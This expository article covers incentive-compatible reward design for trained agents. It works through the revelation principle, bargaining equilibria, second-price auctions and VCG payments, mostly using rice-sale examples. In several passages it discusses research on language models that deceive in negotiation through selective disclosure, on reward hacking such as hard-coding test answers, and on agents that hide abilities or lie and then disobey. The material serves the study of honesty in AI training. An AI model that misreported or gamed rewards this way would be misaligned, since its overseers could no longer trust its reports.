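# Incentive-compatible reward design and the revelation principle for trained agents

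## What it takes for a reward to make honesty optimal

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for parties who each know something the rule-maker does not and will use it to their own advantage. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it, and the three shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics. Much of their work concerns how rules can make honest reporting each party's best choice. Developers who train software agents by reward face the same problem. In incentive-compatible reward design, they try to write a reward that an agent maximizes by honestly reporting what it knows.

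Suppose an agent sells a bag of rice for its owner. The owner could get $1 for the bag elsewhere, so the sale costs the owner $1. The buyer would pay up to $2. The agent's reward is the profit, the sale price minus $1. The buyer asks what the bag costs and proposes a price halfway between the agent's answer and $2. If the agent honestly answers $1, they trade at $1.50, but if it answers $1.40 and the buyer believes it, they trade at $1.70.

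| Cost the agent states | Price | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| $1.40 | $1.70 | $0.70 |
| $1.80 | $1.90 | $0.90 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $2.20 | no sale | $0 |

The agent gains half a cent for every cent it overstates the cost, as long as the buyer believes it, until the stated cost exceeds $2 and the sale falls through.

The agent can gain by overstating its cost even without knowing the buyer's limit. Suppose it knows only that the limit lies between $1 and $3, with every value equally likely, and that the buyer will state it honestly. A stated cost of r leads to a sale whenever the limit v is at least r, and the profit is then (r + v)/2 − 1. The honest answer of $1 earns $0.50 on average. The best answer is about $1.67, which earns about $0.67 on average even though it loses one sale in three. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the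 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account for the public, explains the pattern with the example of a piano. An owner who asks slightly more than the piano is worth to her loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the others.

### The vocabulary

The cost of the rice is the agent's *private information*, or *type*, meaning something one party knows and the rule-maker does not. The figure the agent gives is its *report*, and the agreement to split the difference is a *mechanism*, a fixed rule that turns reports into outcomes and payments. A party's *payoff* is what it gets from the mechanism, here its profit. The $1 and the $2 are *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which the seller and the buyer would still trade.

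A *dominant strategy* is a choice at least as good as any other whatever the other parties do. The seller has no dominant strategy under the split-the-difference rule, because its best figure is whatever figure the buyer is about to name. The rule has *equilibria*, which are combinations of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If both sides know both limits and name their figures at the same moment, $1.60 from each is an equilibrium, and so is $1.20 from each, because a higher figure from the seller would lose the sale and a lower one would cut the price. The honest pair, $1 from the seller and $2 from the buyer, is not an equilibrium, since the seller would do better to name $2.

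A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when honest reporting is each party's best choice, given that the others report honestly. Write U(t, r) for the average payoff of a party whose private information is t and who reports r. Incentive compatibility requires U(t, t) to be at least as large as U(t, r) for every t and every r. Splitting the difference fails this condition, since a seller with t = 1 facing an honest buyer gets $0.50 by reporting 1 and $0.70 by reporting 1.40. Hurwicz's original condition of 1972 was stricter. It required honesty to be a dominant strategy, and later economists relaxed it to the version that holds on average against honest others (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007, *Mechanism Design Theory*). Economists now call a mechanism that meets the stricter condition *strategyproof*.

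Some simple rules do meet it. Suppose an outsider fixes the price at $1.50 before anyone speaks, and the sale goes ahead only if the seller reports a cost of at most $1.50 and the buyer reports a limit of at least $1.50. The seller's report affects whether a sale happens but not the price. A seller with a cost of $1 gains nothing by overstating it, and a seller with a cost of $1.70 who understates it risks selling at a loss. But the rule blocks some worthwhile sales. If the rice costs $1.60 and the buyer would pay $2, there is no sale. This rule is also a *direct mechanism*, one that asks each party for its private information. The revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, lets economists confine their search for the best mechanism to direct ones in which honesty is optimal.

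An agent that both reports and acts can cheat in its actions as well as its reports. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) therefore requires *obedience* along with honesty, meaning that the agent takes the action the mechanism recommends after the report. For example, a rice seller might understate its cost to win a sale and then deliver less rice than it sold. The reward has to make this combination of lying and disobeying unprofitable, and making each one unprofitable on its own may not be enough.

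### Honest reports, true reports and conversation

An honest report matches what the agent believes, even if the belief is wrong. Suppose the agent believes the cost is $1 because the owner forgot to mention 20 cents of transport. If it reports $1, it is honest but mistaken. If it claims $1.20 to push up the price, it is lying, even though the figure is correct. Incentive compatibility concerns the match between report and belief, so a reward that compares the report with the facts makes honesty optimal only if stating its belief is also the agent's best way of matching the facts.

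The definitions above also assume a report in a fixed format, a single number in a slot meant for a cost, but real negotiation is less restricted. In *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two language models bargain over groceries, and in each round both submit a price offer and a free-form message. The private information is clear, since each model's instructions state its reservation price. But a seller who asks for $1.70 makes no claim about its cost, whereas one who writes "I barely break even on this" does. Another language model grades the honesty of the better-informed side's messages from 0 to 4: 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, 2 for withholding information without lying, 3 for openness that still serves the speaker's interest, and 4 for help given against that interest.

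A theorem about one reported number doesn't cover subtler forms of deception, which matter in practice. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deception in language-model reasoning, includes a used-car sale in which the seller has a private list of defects and the buyer asks about them one at a time. It reports that the seller often deceives without an outright lie, by disclosing selectively, playing down a fault or giving evasive reassurance. When the format is fixed, a researcher can measure dishonesty by subtracting the true value from the reported one, but in free conversation someone has to judge it, and the result depends on the judge.

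### How a reward differs from a payment

Developers apply such rewards through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. In the bargaining experiments, each training step covered 64 scenarios with 16 attempts at each. The algorithm ranked each scenario's 16 attempts by profit and made the choices in the higher-ranked ones more likely. The trainer's own aim affects this process only indirectly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models one agent that answers questions and another that audits the answers. Its theory is based on the same sequence, in which rewards induce behaviour and the behaviour then determines what the trainer gets.

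Much of the economics carries over to trained agents. The condition U(t, t) ≥ U(t, r) compares what an agent earns by reporting honestly with what it earns by reporting something else, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a shopkeeper, even if the network doesn't understand the comparison. Bergemann and colleagues describe two routes by which a model may come to misreport. In one, the model's reasoning takes account of how its report will affect its later treatment. In the other, training removes only the misconduct that the overseer detects, so repeated selection produces the same pattern without strategic reasoning.

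Some of the differences favour the trainer. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards, unlike money, are free and, in their model, unbounded. If a score rewards honesty even slightly more than misreporting, the designer can multiply the score until the difference outweighs any finite private gain from misreporting. Multiplying the rice seller's profit by a hundred would not help, since overstating would still earn more. A model also cannot opt out of training, so the trainer need not meet economists' usual requirement that no party do worse by taking part.

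How much scaling the reward helps depends on the training procedure. The bargaining experiments replaced each reward by its rank among the 16 attempts, so doubling every reward would have changed nothing. Ranking can even reverse an incentive. Suppose that honesty always earns 0, while a certain lie earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the tenth time. The lie earns 1.1 less on average, but it outranks honesty nine times in ten, so an algorithm that learns from average ranks would favour it. A proof about expected reward therefore has to be about the quantity the algorithm uses, which may not be the reward the developer wrote.

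Other differences make the trainer's task harder. An economist can usually assume that people want money, but a trained agent need not want its reward. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), on the grounds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the computations that get stronger concern rubbish and bins, and the robot need not come to care about the button. In a later essay, Turner distinguishes wanting reward from "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended solution such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. The rice seller illustrates the distinction, since it could learn to overstate its costs because doing so was rewarded, without caring about the reward.

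The claim is disputed. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that Gwern, another writer on machine learning, holds reward to be the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. For example, a simple training algorithm could produce a network that itself plans ahead for reward. In a 2025 note, TurnTrout also conceded that he had overlooked in his original argument that a language model already contains thoughts about reward from its pretraining on text, and that training may well reinforce them. The proofs of incentive compatibility hold whoever is right, because they only rank behaviours by the reward they receive. But what an agent does once the rewards stop may depend a good deal on who is right. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by assuming that the agent chooses according to the sum of the reward and its own unknown preferences.

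A trained agent may also never try the best action. The theorems that guarantee convergence to the optimum require the algorithm to try every action, and TurnTrout objects that real agents do not explore this way because doing so would soon destroy them. The same problem arises in less extreme settings. If a language model overstates its cost in all 16 attempts at a scenario, the algorithm has no honest attempt to compare them with, so the higher reward for honesty has no effect.

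The last difference is that a trainer often knows the private facts, having invented the scenario, whereas mechanism design exists because the rule-maker does not know them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew both reservation prices at random from ranges that a language model had generated, and they used both to calculate the reward, which was the agent's share of the gap between the two prices. They could also have subtracted a penalty for every cent between the seller's claimed cost and its real one. A trainer needs a clever payment rule during training only when it cannot look up the fact in question, such as a real shopkeeper's costs or how confident a model is in its own answer, since the trainer did not choose that confidence.

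### Three questions and the evidence for each

There are three questions to answer: whether honesty is optimal under the reward, whether training finds that optimum, and whether the trained agent stays honest outside training. The evidence comes from proofs, simulations of learning algorithms, and training experiments with language models. A good answer to one question can leave the others open.

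A proof can settle whether honesty is optimal without training an agent. The table of rice prices is a small proof that a profit reward does not make honesty optimal when the difference is split. An experiment is poor evidence on this point, because an agent that stays honest under the profit reward may never have tried overstating. But a proof may not apply to the trained agent if it makes wrong assumptions about which reports the agent can make, what the agent knows, or whether the quantity in the theorem is the one the algorithm uses.

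Simulations and training experiments can test whether training finds the optimum. In a simulation, the researcher can work out the best strategy in advance, then run a simple learning algorithm many times and see where it ends up. These results may not transfer to language models, which have tendencies from pretraining that simple algorithms lack. Training experiments include those tendencies, but often without a known optimum to compare the results with.

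Only tests in situations that the trainer did not reward give direct evidence of whether honesty lasts. If the trainer checks every report, an agent that always reports honestly earns exactly the same as one that does so only when somebody can check, so no theorem about the reward can distinguish them. TurnTrout makes the general point with an agent rewarded for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object around. Training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Tests outside the rewarded situations differ in how far they depart from training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer only against sellers who did not know its limit, prices also moved in its favour under the three other arrangements of who knew what, but those were still simulated bargains over the same sort of groceries. A sale in which the owner's real costs are at stake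 and nobody is scoring the conversation is much further from the training.

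## Proofs: the revelation principle and its assumptions

Under the split-the-difference rule, the rice seller earns more by overstating its cost, and the buyer would earn more by understating its limit. The revelation principle shows that making agents honest doesn't require changing the resulting prices or sales. For any equilibrium under any rules, however much lying it involves, some direct mechanism leads to the same outcome for every combination of private facts, and honest reporting is an equilibrium of that mechanism.

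Allan Gibbard proved the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. If every party has a dominant strategy under a rule, then honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct version of that rule. But in most bargaining a party's best message depends on what it expects from the others. A later version covers this case with *Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each party knows its own private information, assigns probabilities to everyone else's, and cannot raise its average payoff by changing how it reports. Several economists found this version independently. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), lists five papers, including his own of 1979 and *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979).

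Soviet research produced a result similar to the revelation principle earlier. According to Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), V.N. Burkov formulated a "fair play principle" in 1969 for planners who rely on reports from the units they oversee. The planner gives each unit the plan that would suit it best if its report were true, so the unit has no reason to distort the report. Novikov belongs to Burkov's school, but he doesn't claim that the two results are the same. A planner with one reporting unit loses nothing by using such rules, but for several units the school has proved this only for particular kinds of mechanism.

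### The proof

Let t be the list of the parties' private information and s(t) the list of messages they send in equilibrium under the old rules, where each party's message depends only on its own information. The old rules, g, turn these messages into the outcome g(s(t)). In the new mechanism, each party reports its private information to the designer, who works out the messages the parties would have sent under the old rules and applies those rules to them. The new mechanism therefore turns a list of reports t into the outcome h(t) = g(s(t)). If everyone reports honestly, this is the same outcome as under the old rules.

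Suppose a party with information t reports r instead. The designer then sends the message s(r) on its behalf. But the party could have sent s(r) itself under the old rules, and s(t) gave it at least as high a payoff, so the false report cannot do better than the honest one. If s(t) was a dominant strategy, this holds whatever the other parties do, so honesty is dominant too. If s(t) was only a best reply to the others' equilibrium strategies, honesty is a best reply to honest reports, because the designer turns those reports into the same strategies.

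The argument assumes nothing about the old rules except that the parties were in equilibrium under them. The rules could be those of an auction, an employment contract or a month-long negotiation.

### A bargain with shading on both sides

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a bargain of this kind in 1983, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. It resembles the rice sale, except that each side knows only its own limit. The buyer and the seller submit sealed offers. In the simplest case, the seller's cost c and the buyer's limit v both lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between.

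In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4. To check the seller's side, note that the buyer's formula spreads bids evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises its ask a by a tiny amount, it gains half that amount on each sale it still makes, and bids between a and 3/4 produce those sales. It also loses the sales to buyers who bid just above a, and each of those was worth a − c. The two effects balance when (3/4 − a)/2 = a − c, which gives a = 2c/3 + 1/4. The same reasoning gives the buyer's formula. (A seller with a cost above 3/4 would ask less than its cost, but no buyer bids that much, so it never sells.)

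The bid reaches the ask only if v is at least 1/4 more than c, and the price is then (v + c)/3 + 1/6.

| Buyer's limit v | Seller's cost c | Bid | Ask | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.683 | 0.450 | trade at 0.567 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.617 | 0.583 | trade at 0.600 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.483 | 0.517 | no trade |

The pair in the last row miss a deal worth 0.2 between them. About 44% of the pairs who could have traded at a profit fail to trade, but the deals they miss are the small ones, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can prevent all such losses in a bargain like this without an outside subsidy.

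The direct version replaces the sealed offers with a computer program to which each side reports its limit. The program arranges a trade whenever the reported v is at least 1/4 more than the reported c, at the price (v + c)/3 + 1/6. Every row of the table has the same result as before. Honesty is now each side's best choice against an honest opponent. A seller with a cost of 0.30 earns 0.101 on average by reporting 0.30, and 0.096 by reporting either 0.20 or 0.40. For any seller with a chance of selling, a false report reduces average profit by half the square of the error, so small lies lose very little.

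The last pair still doesn't trade. The program now shades the offers as the parties did before, turning a report of 0.40 into the seller's earlier ask of 0.517. A developer who rewards an agent with its profit in the sealed-offer game therefore can't cite the theorem to justify expecting honest offers, since an ask of 0.517 remains optimal there. To make honesty optimal, the developer has to replace the game for both the buyer and the seller.

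The theorem doesn't extend to conversation either. If the two agents talk before using the mechanism and the seller claims that it barely breaks even, that claim isn't a report in the mechanism, so the proof doesn't show that the seller has an incentive to make it honestly.

### What the designer has to know, and which equilibrium follows

The program's formula comes from the assumption that limits and costs lie between 0 and 1. If buyers' limits run up to 1.3, with every value equally likely, a seller facing honest buyers does best to overstate its cost by 0.1. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that such a mechanism requires the planner to know what probabilities the parties assign to one another's characteristics. They also stress that few economic problems have a satisfactory solution in dominant strategies, which would avoid this requirement.

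The direct version also has a dishonest equilibrium. Every seller with a cost of at most 0.5 reports 0.375, and every other seller reports 1. Every buyer with a limit of at least 0.5 reports 0.625, and every other buyer reports 0. The reports 0.625 and 0.375 are exactly 1/4 apart, so these parties trade, at a price of 0.5. A seller who raised its report from 0.375 would lose the sale, and one who lowered it would only reduce the price it receives. The same holds in reverse for buyers, so nobody gains by changing their report. A buyer with a limit of 0.60 and a seller with a cost of 0.40, who don't trade when everyone is honest, now do. But a buyer with a limit of 0.90 and a seller with a cost of 0.55 no longer trade.

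The theorem guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will reach it. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which the original rules always lead to an outcome the planner accepts, while the direct version adds dishonest dominant strategies that lead to one the planner doesn't accept. They find the example less troubling than it looks, because a party that does equally well by lying or telling the truth may well tell the truth. They also prove that, for dominant strategies, the problem disappears if no party is ever indifferent between two outcomes. There is less reason to assume that an algorithm trained by reward will tell the truth when lying does equally well.

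### Searching among honest mechanisms

The theorem lets economists restrict their search to direct mechanisms, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes are not meant to describe real institutions. A researcher finds the best direct mechanism, a well-defined mathematical task, and then looks for a realistic procedure with the same results.

Myerson's lecture includes a small search of this kind. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. A seller who values it at $0 or a buyer who values it at $100 is eager, and the others are reluctant. If a mediator asks both for their values and sets the price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher, an eager seller earns $30 on average by reporting honestly and $45 by claiming that the object is worth $80.

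Myerson then considers mediators who treat the two sides alike. Two eager parties always trade at $50, and two reluctant ones never trade. An eager party trades with a reluctant one with probability q and makes a profit of y when it does. An honest eager party expects 0.5qy + 25, while one that pretends to be reluctant expects 0.5q(100 − y). Honesty is optimal if the first figure is at least the second. Also, y can't exceed $20, or the reluctant party would lose by trading. The largest q that meets both conditions is 5/6, with y at $20. An eager party then expects $33.33 whether it lies or not. The mediator must therefore block one in six trades between an eager party and a reluctant one to keep eager parties from pretending to be reluctant. By the revelation principle, the limit of 5/6 also applies to any haggling procedure that treats the two sides alike and lets a reluctant party walk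 away from a loss.

These figures depend on each side reporting in confidence. If the seller hears that the buyer is eager before making its own report, it earns $50 by reporting honestly, but pretending to be reluctant earns it $80 five times in six, or about $67 on average. The mechanism therefore breaks if the two agents can overhear each other or talk before they report.

### Small cases in which the theorem fails

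Confidentiality matters because the proof assumes that each party's original message depends only on that party's own information. Novikov notes that the principle needn't hold when a party's equilibrium message depends on everybody's information, and the rice sale shows why. If both sides know both limits, it is an equilibrium for each to name the midpoint, which is $1.50 when the limits are $1 and $2. If a designer who knows neither limit instead asks each side for its own and names the midpoint for them, this is the split-the-difference rule again, and the seller gains by overstating its cost. The original equilibrium relied on the seller knowing the buyer's limit, which the seller's report of its own cost doesn't include.

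The principle also assumes that the designer keeps its word. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) state it for a principal, the party who sets the rules, who "can commit" to the mechanism. Suppose that a merchant would pay up to $2 for a bag of rice, and that the seller's cost is $1 one time in four and $1.60 otherwise. If the merchant makes an offer without asking about the cost, its best offer is $1.60, which earns 40 cents for certain, whereas an offer of $1 earns a dollar only one time in four. So every seller trades at $1.60. In the direct version, the merchant would ask for the cost and pay $1.60 whatever the answer. But if the merchant can change its mind, it will offer $1 to a seller who admits to a cost of $1. A low-cost seller who expects this will claim $1.60 instead, so no honest equilibrium reproduces the original outcome.

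In 2001, Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed how the revelation principle changes when the designer can't commit to how it will use an agent's report. With a single agent, the designer can still limit itself to asking for the private information, but it can't count on an honest answer every time. A reward program acts as a commitment as long as the developer leaves it unchanged. But if the developer also uses a model's honest answers to decide how to train it next, the reward program doesn't commit the developer to any particular use of those answers.

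With several designers, an agent may learn things from one that matter to another. Suppose two shops compete to buy a single bag that is worth $2 to either shop and costs the seller $1, and everyone knows these values. Each shop promises to pay $1.20, or to match the other shop's written offer if that is higher, and the seller picks at random when the offers tie. Neither shop gains by offering $1.30, because the other would match it, so $1.20 is an equilibrium. If the shops' rules could depend only on the seller's cost, either shop could offer $1.21 and be sure of getting the bag. The matching promise depends on the rival shop's offer, which is not part of the seller's original private information.

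*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies designers who can also tell different agents different things in private. An auctioneer, for example, might disclose the lowest acceptable price to only some bidders. Attar and colleagues show that private disclosure supports outcomes that no set of standard mechanisms can, however rich the messages. They restore the revelation principle by having each designer ask each agent for its private information and for the signals it received from the other designers. Reporting both honestly is then an equilibrium. They also prove that further rounds of communication add nothing if there are at least two agents. Their setting covers an agent that trades on several platforms, each with its own rules.

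The standard proof also assumes that anyone can make any report, an assumption that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont dropped in 1986. Suppose bags of rice weigh 8, 9 or 10 kilos, and a merchant can detect an overstatement of two kilos but not of one. The merchant wants to approve only the sellers of 9-kilo and 10-kilo bags. It can do so by approving only those who report 10 kilos, because the 9-kilo seller can lie and be approved, while the 8-kilo seller would be caught making the same claim. If the rule instead relied on sellers reporting honestly, it would have to approve reports of 9 kilos, and then the 8-kilo seller would report 9, so the merchant can get the outcome it wants only if the 9-kilo seller lies.

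Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer studied the related case in which lying is possible but costly. Suppose the merchant cannot detect padding, but a seller must pay $1 to pad a bag by one kilo and $3 to pad it by two. If approval is worth $2, the rule that demands 10 kilos still works, because the 9-kilo seller will pay $1 to pad its bag but the 8-kilo seller won't pay $3. Under the honest rule, the 8-kilo seller would pay $1 to reach 9 and be approved. An agent that pretraining has left reluctant to tell large lies but not small ones might behave like these sellers. Rewarding only a high claim could then sort such agents better than any rule that makes honesty optimal.

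### Agents that can hide abilities and then act

In the theorem as stated so far, the game ends once the outcome is chosen. But an agent that runs a program or delivers a parcel chooses its own action after reporting, and a designer may not know what it wants or can do. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version for this case, in which an agent's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its private payoff from each action in each state of the world, its beliefs about that state, and the quality of the information it will receive later.

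A strong agent can fail a test on purpose, but a weak one can't pass a test that is beyond it. In the model, an agent can claim to be another type only if it can pass every test that the other type can. This relation is transitive, so if type A can pass for type B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. The rice scales example violates transitivity because the 8-kilo seller can pass for the 9-kilo one, who can pass for the 10-kilo one, but the 8-kilo seller can't pass for the 10-kilo one. The assumption suits certificates that an agent can withhold but not forge, but it suits a test less well if an agent can inflate its score by a few points but not by many.

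The agent first reports a type that it can claim. The mechanism returns a plan that recommends an action for each signal the agent might receive. The agent then privately observes its signal and acts. It gets its private payoff plus a reward that can depend on the report, the action and the state of the world. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition.

The proof extends the one above. It starts from any mechanism, with any messages and replies, and an equilibrium under it. When an agent reports a type, the new mechanism computes the message this type would have sent, draws the reply the old mechanism would have given, and recommends whatever this type would then have done after each signal. It uses the reward schedule that message would have triggered. An agent that reports honestly and follows the recommendations reproduces the old outcome.

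Now suppose an agent reports another type and then acts as it pleases. Under the old rules, it could have sent that type's message and chosen the same actions. This step relies on the one-sided structure, because the model assumes that an agent able to claim a type can also send every message available to that type. The deviation wasn't profitable in the old equilibrium, so it can't be profitable now.

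The deviation in the proof combines a lie with disobedience. For example, a shop pays an agent to repair machines. The agent can tell whether a fault is easy or hard, but the shop can see only how long the agent works. The shop wants quick work on easy faults and slow work on hard ones. It pays $5 after a report of "easy", however long the work takes. After a report of "hard", it pays $9 for slow work and $6 for quick work. Slow work costs the agent $5 in effort, and quick work on an easy fault costs nothing. When the fault is easy, the agent has these choices:

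| Report | Work | Pay | Effort | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| easy | quick | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| easy | slow | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| hard | slow | $9 | $5 | $4 |
| hard | quick | $6 | $0 | $6 |

When the fault is easy, lying and then working slowly as instructed earns less than honesty, and so does working slowly after an honest report. But the agent can earn $6 by claiming that the fault is hard and then working quickly. When the fault is hard, assume that quick work costs the agent $8 because the customer brings the machine back. Honesty and slow work then earn $4, more than any alternative. The shop can remove the incentive to lie and work quickly by paying no more than $5 for quick work after a report of "hard". A trainer who tested for lying and disobedience separately would have found nothing wrong with the original scheme.

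### Which behaviour rewards can support

The revelation principle narrows the designer's search, but it doesn't establish whether rewards exist that support a given behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues answer that question with two conditions on cycles. The special case in which each type has a single action and can claim to be any other type goes back to Jean-Charles Rochet in 1987, and a few numbers are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a trainer faces two types of agent, one that strongly prefers long answers and one that mildly prefers them, with these private payoffs.

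| | Long answer | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very fond | 5 | 1 |
| Mildly fond | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the trainer wants long answers from the very fond type and short ones from the mildly fond type. Let b be the extra reward for a short answer. The mildly fond type gives a short answer if 2 + b is at least 3, and the very fond type gives a long one if 5 is at least 1 + b, so any b from 1 to 4 works.

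If the trainer wants the reverse, the very fond type gives short answers only if b is at least 4, and the mildly fond type gives long ones only if b is at most 1. No reward satisfies both. The cycle condition shows this without solving for b. It requires that each type's payoff from its own assigned action, minus its payoff from the other type's assigned action, sum to at least zero over both types. The sum is (5 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 3 for the first arrangement and (1 − 5) + (3 − 2) = −3 for the reverse. With more types, the sum must be at least zero around every loop in which each type considers claiming to be the next.

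Larger rewards don't make the reverse arrangement work, because the reward depends only on the report and the answer, so an agent of either type can collect it by making the same report.

The condition is weaker when one type has an ability that the other lacks. If the very fond type has a skill that the mildly fond type lacks, and claiming to be very fond requires proof of that skill, the mildly fond type can no longer make the claim, which breaks the loop. The trainer can then give a reward of 5 for a short answer after the very fond type has proved its skill, and allow only long answers after the other report. The very fond type gets 6 if it reports honestly and 5 if it hides its skill, so the reverse arrangement becomes possible.

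The other condition concerns the signal that the agent receives after making a given report. The arithmetic is the same if the rows of the table are two signals that one agent might receive. The trainer sees the answer but not the signal, so it can't use rewards to get short answers after one signal and long ones after the other if the agent's own preference for long answers is stronger after the first. The two conditions interact because an agent that lies about its type chooses its best action again after the signal, as the repair agent did. The check on reports therefore has to value each false report at the highest payoff the lying agent could get after making it.

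The conditions assume rewards that don't vary with the state of the world. For a finite set of types and a fixed target behaviour, a linear program can decide in a reasonable time whether suitable rewards exist. Finding the best behaviour that rewards can support is much harder in general. A designer who can observe both the action and the state exactly can set a reward for every combination of the two and get the behaviour it wants. If it observes the state but not the action, it can use rewards to elicit the agent's beliefs about the state, but not its preferences or abilities.

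An agent may report and act many times over months of work for the same owner, and its abilities and aims may change during that time. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the revelation principle to this case. The designer may see only the public results of the agent's actions, so rewards can depend only on those results. The new mechanism keeps a running record of the messages the agent would have sent under the old rules, and applies the old rules to that record in each period.

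Deviations can now stretch over time. A rice seller might understate its cost in January to win a contract, deliver short bags in February, and blame the harvest in March. The old equilibrium must have ruled out the whole sequence, since the agent could have carried it out under the old rules too. Tian shows that, under technical conditions that always hold when the number of periods is finite, the designer can check honesty and obedience one period at a time, as long as each check includes the effect of the agent's report and action on its future payoffs. The mechanism must ensure that lying and then doing whatever suits the seller best pays no more than honesty would have, but it doesn't have to make a seller that lied in January follow the February plan.

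## Proofs: payments that make honest reports optimal in auctions and bargaining

The direct version of the sealed-offer bargain works only if its designer knows how likely each cost and limit is, and honesty is the best choice only against an honest opponent. Some payment rules need neither condition, because they make honesty a dominant strategy. The simplest is for selling one item to one of several bidders.

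### The second-price auction

Suppose several agents submit sealed bids for a bag of rice. The highest bidder gets the rice but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bids are $2.00, $1.70 and $1.40, the $2.00 bidder pays $1.70. Vickrey (1961) proposed this price in place of the winner's own bid in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*.

Simpler payment rules don't make honest bids optimal. In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan first considers giving the item to the highest bidder for free, but then every agent would bid a huge sum. If the winner pays its own bid, an agent that values the item at $2.00 gains nothing by bidding $2.00. It would do better to bid $1.71 and gain 29 cents if it wins, but to choose the best bid it has to guess what the others will bid.

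To see why charging the second-highest bid works, suppose the rice is worth v to one agent and the highest bid from anyone else is p. The agent doesn't know p and can't influence it.

| | Agent bids more than p | Agent bids less than p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p is below v | wins and gains v − p | loses and gets 0 |
| p is above v | wins and is worse off by p − v | loses and gets 0 |

If p is below v, the agent does better by winning, and every bid above p, including the honest bid v, wins at the same price. If p is above v, the agent does better by losing, and the honest bid loses. If p equals v, the agent gets nothing either way. The honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other for every p, which makes it a dominant strategy.

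The honest bid often earns no more than many other bids. Against a rival bid of $1.70, an agent that values the rice at $2 earns 30 cents whether it bids $1.71, $2 or $5, so an algorithm that learns only from its own earnings may not settle on $2.

A shop that buys from one of several sellers can use the same rule in reverse, so that the seller with the lowest ask makes the sale and receives the second-lowest ask. If three sellers have costs of $1.00, $1.30 and $1.60 and report them honestly, the first sells at $1.30. Under the split-the-difference rule, a seller with a cost of $1 gained by claiming $1.40, but here that claim would lose it the sale.

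### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 developed payments that do the same for joint decisions. Economists call the combined method the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, mechanism. Suppose three shops share a delivery van and must agree on a delivery time. The table shows how much each time is worth to each shop, in dollars.

| | Morning | Noon | Evening |
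| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Shop B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Shop C | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The rule picks the time with the highest reported total, which is noon. Without payments, shop A could claim that a morning delivery is worth $8 to it and get one. Under VCG, each shop pays what its report costs the others. Without shop A, the van would come in the evening, which is worth $6 to B and C together. Noon is worth $5 to them, so A pays $1. By the same reasoning, B pays $2 and C pays nothing. If A claims $8 for the morning, B and C get nothing instead of $6, so A pays $6 for a delivery worth $5 to it.

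In general, let v_j(a) be the value that party j reports for outcome a, and let a* be the outcome with the highest reported total. Party i pays

payment_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*)

where h_i can be any amount that doesn't depend on party i's own report. The party's payoff is its true value for a* minus this payment. That equals its true value plus the others' reported values, minus h_i. So the party receives the total value of the outcome less a term it cannot affect, and it wants the rule to choose the outcome with the highest total. The rule does exactly this if the party reports honestly. A lie can only move the choice to an outcome whose total is the same or lower. Since the argument takes the others' reports as given, it holds even if they are lying.

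The payments in the van example use Clarke's choice of h_i, the highest total the others could have had without party i. If no party attaches a negative value to any outcome, nobody receives money and no honest party ends up worse off. The second-price auction is a special case, because the winner keeps the runner-up from getting an item the runner-up values at the second-highest bid. The simplest choice is h_i = 0. The mechanism then pays each shop what the others gain, a total of $14 for a delivery worth $7. Nisan remarks that this usually makes no sense because the mechanism pays out so much.

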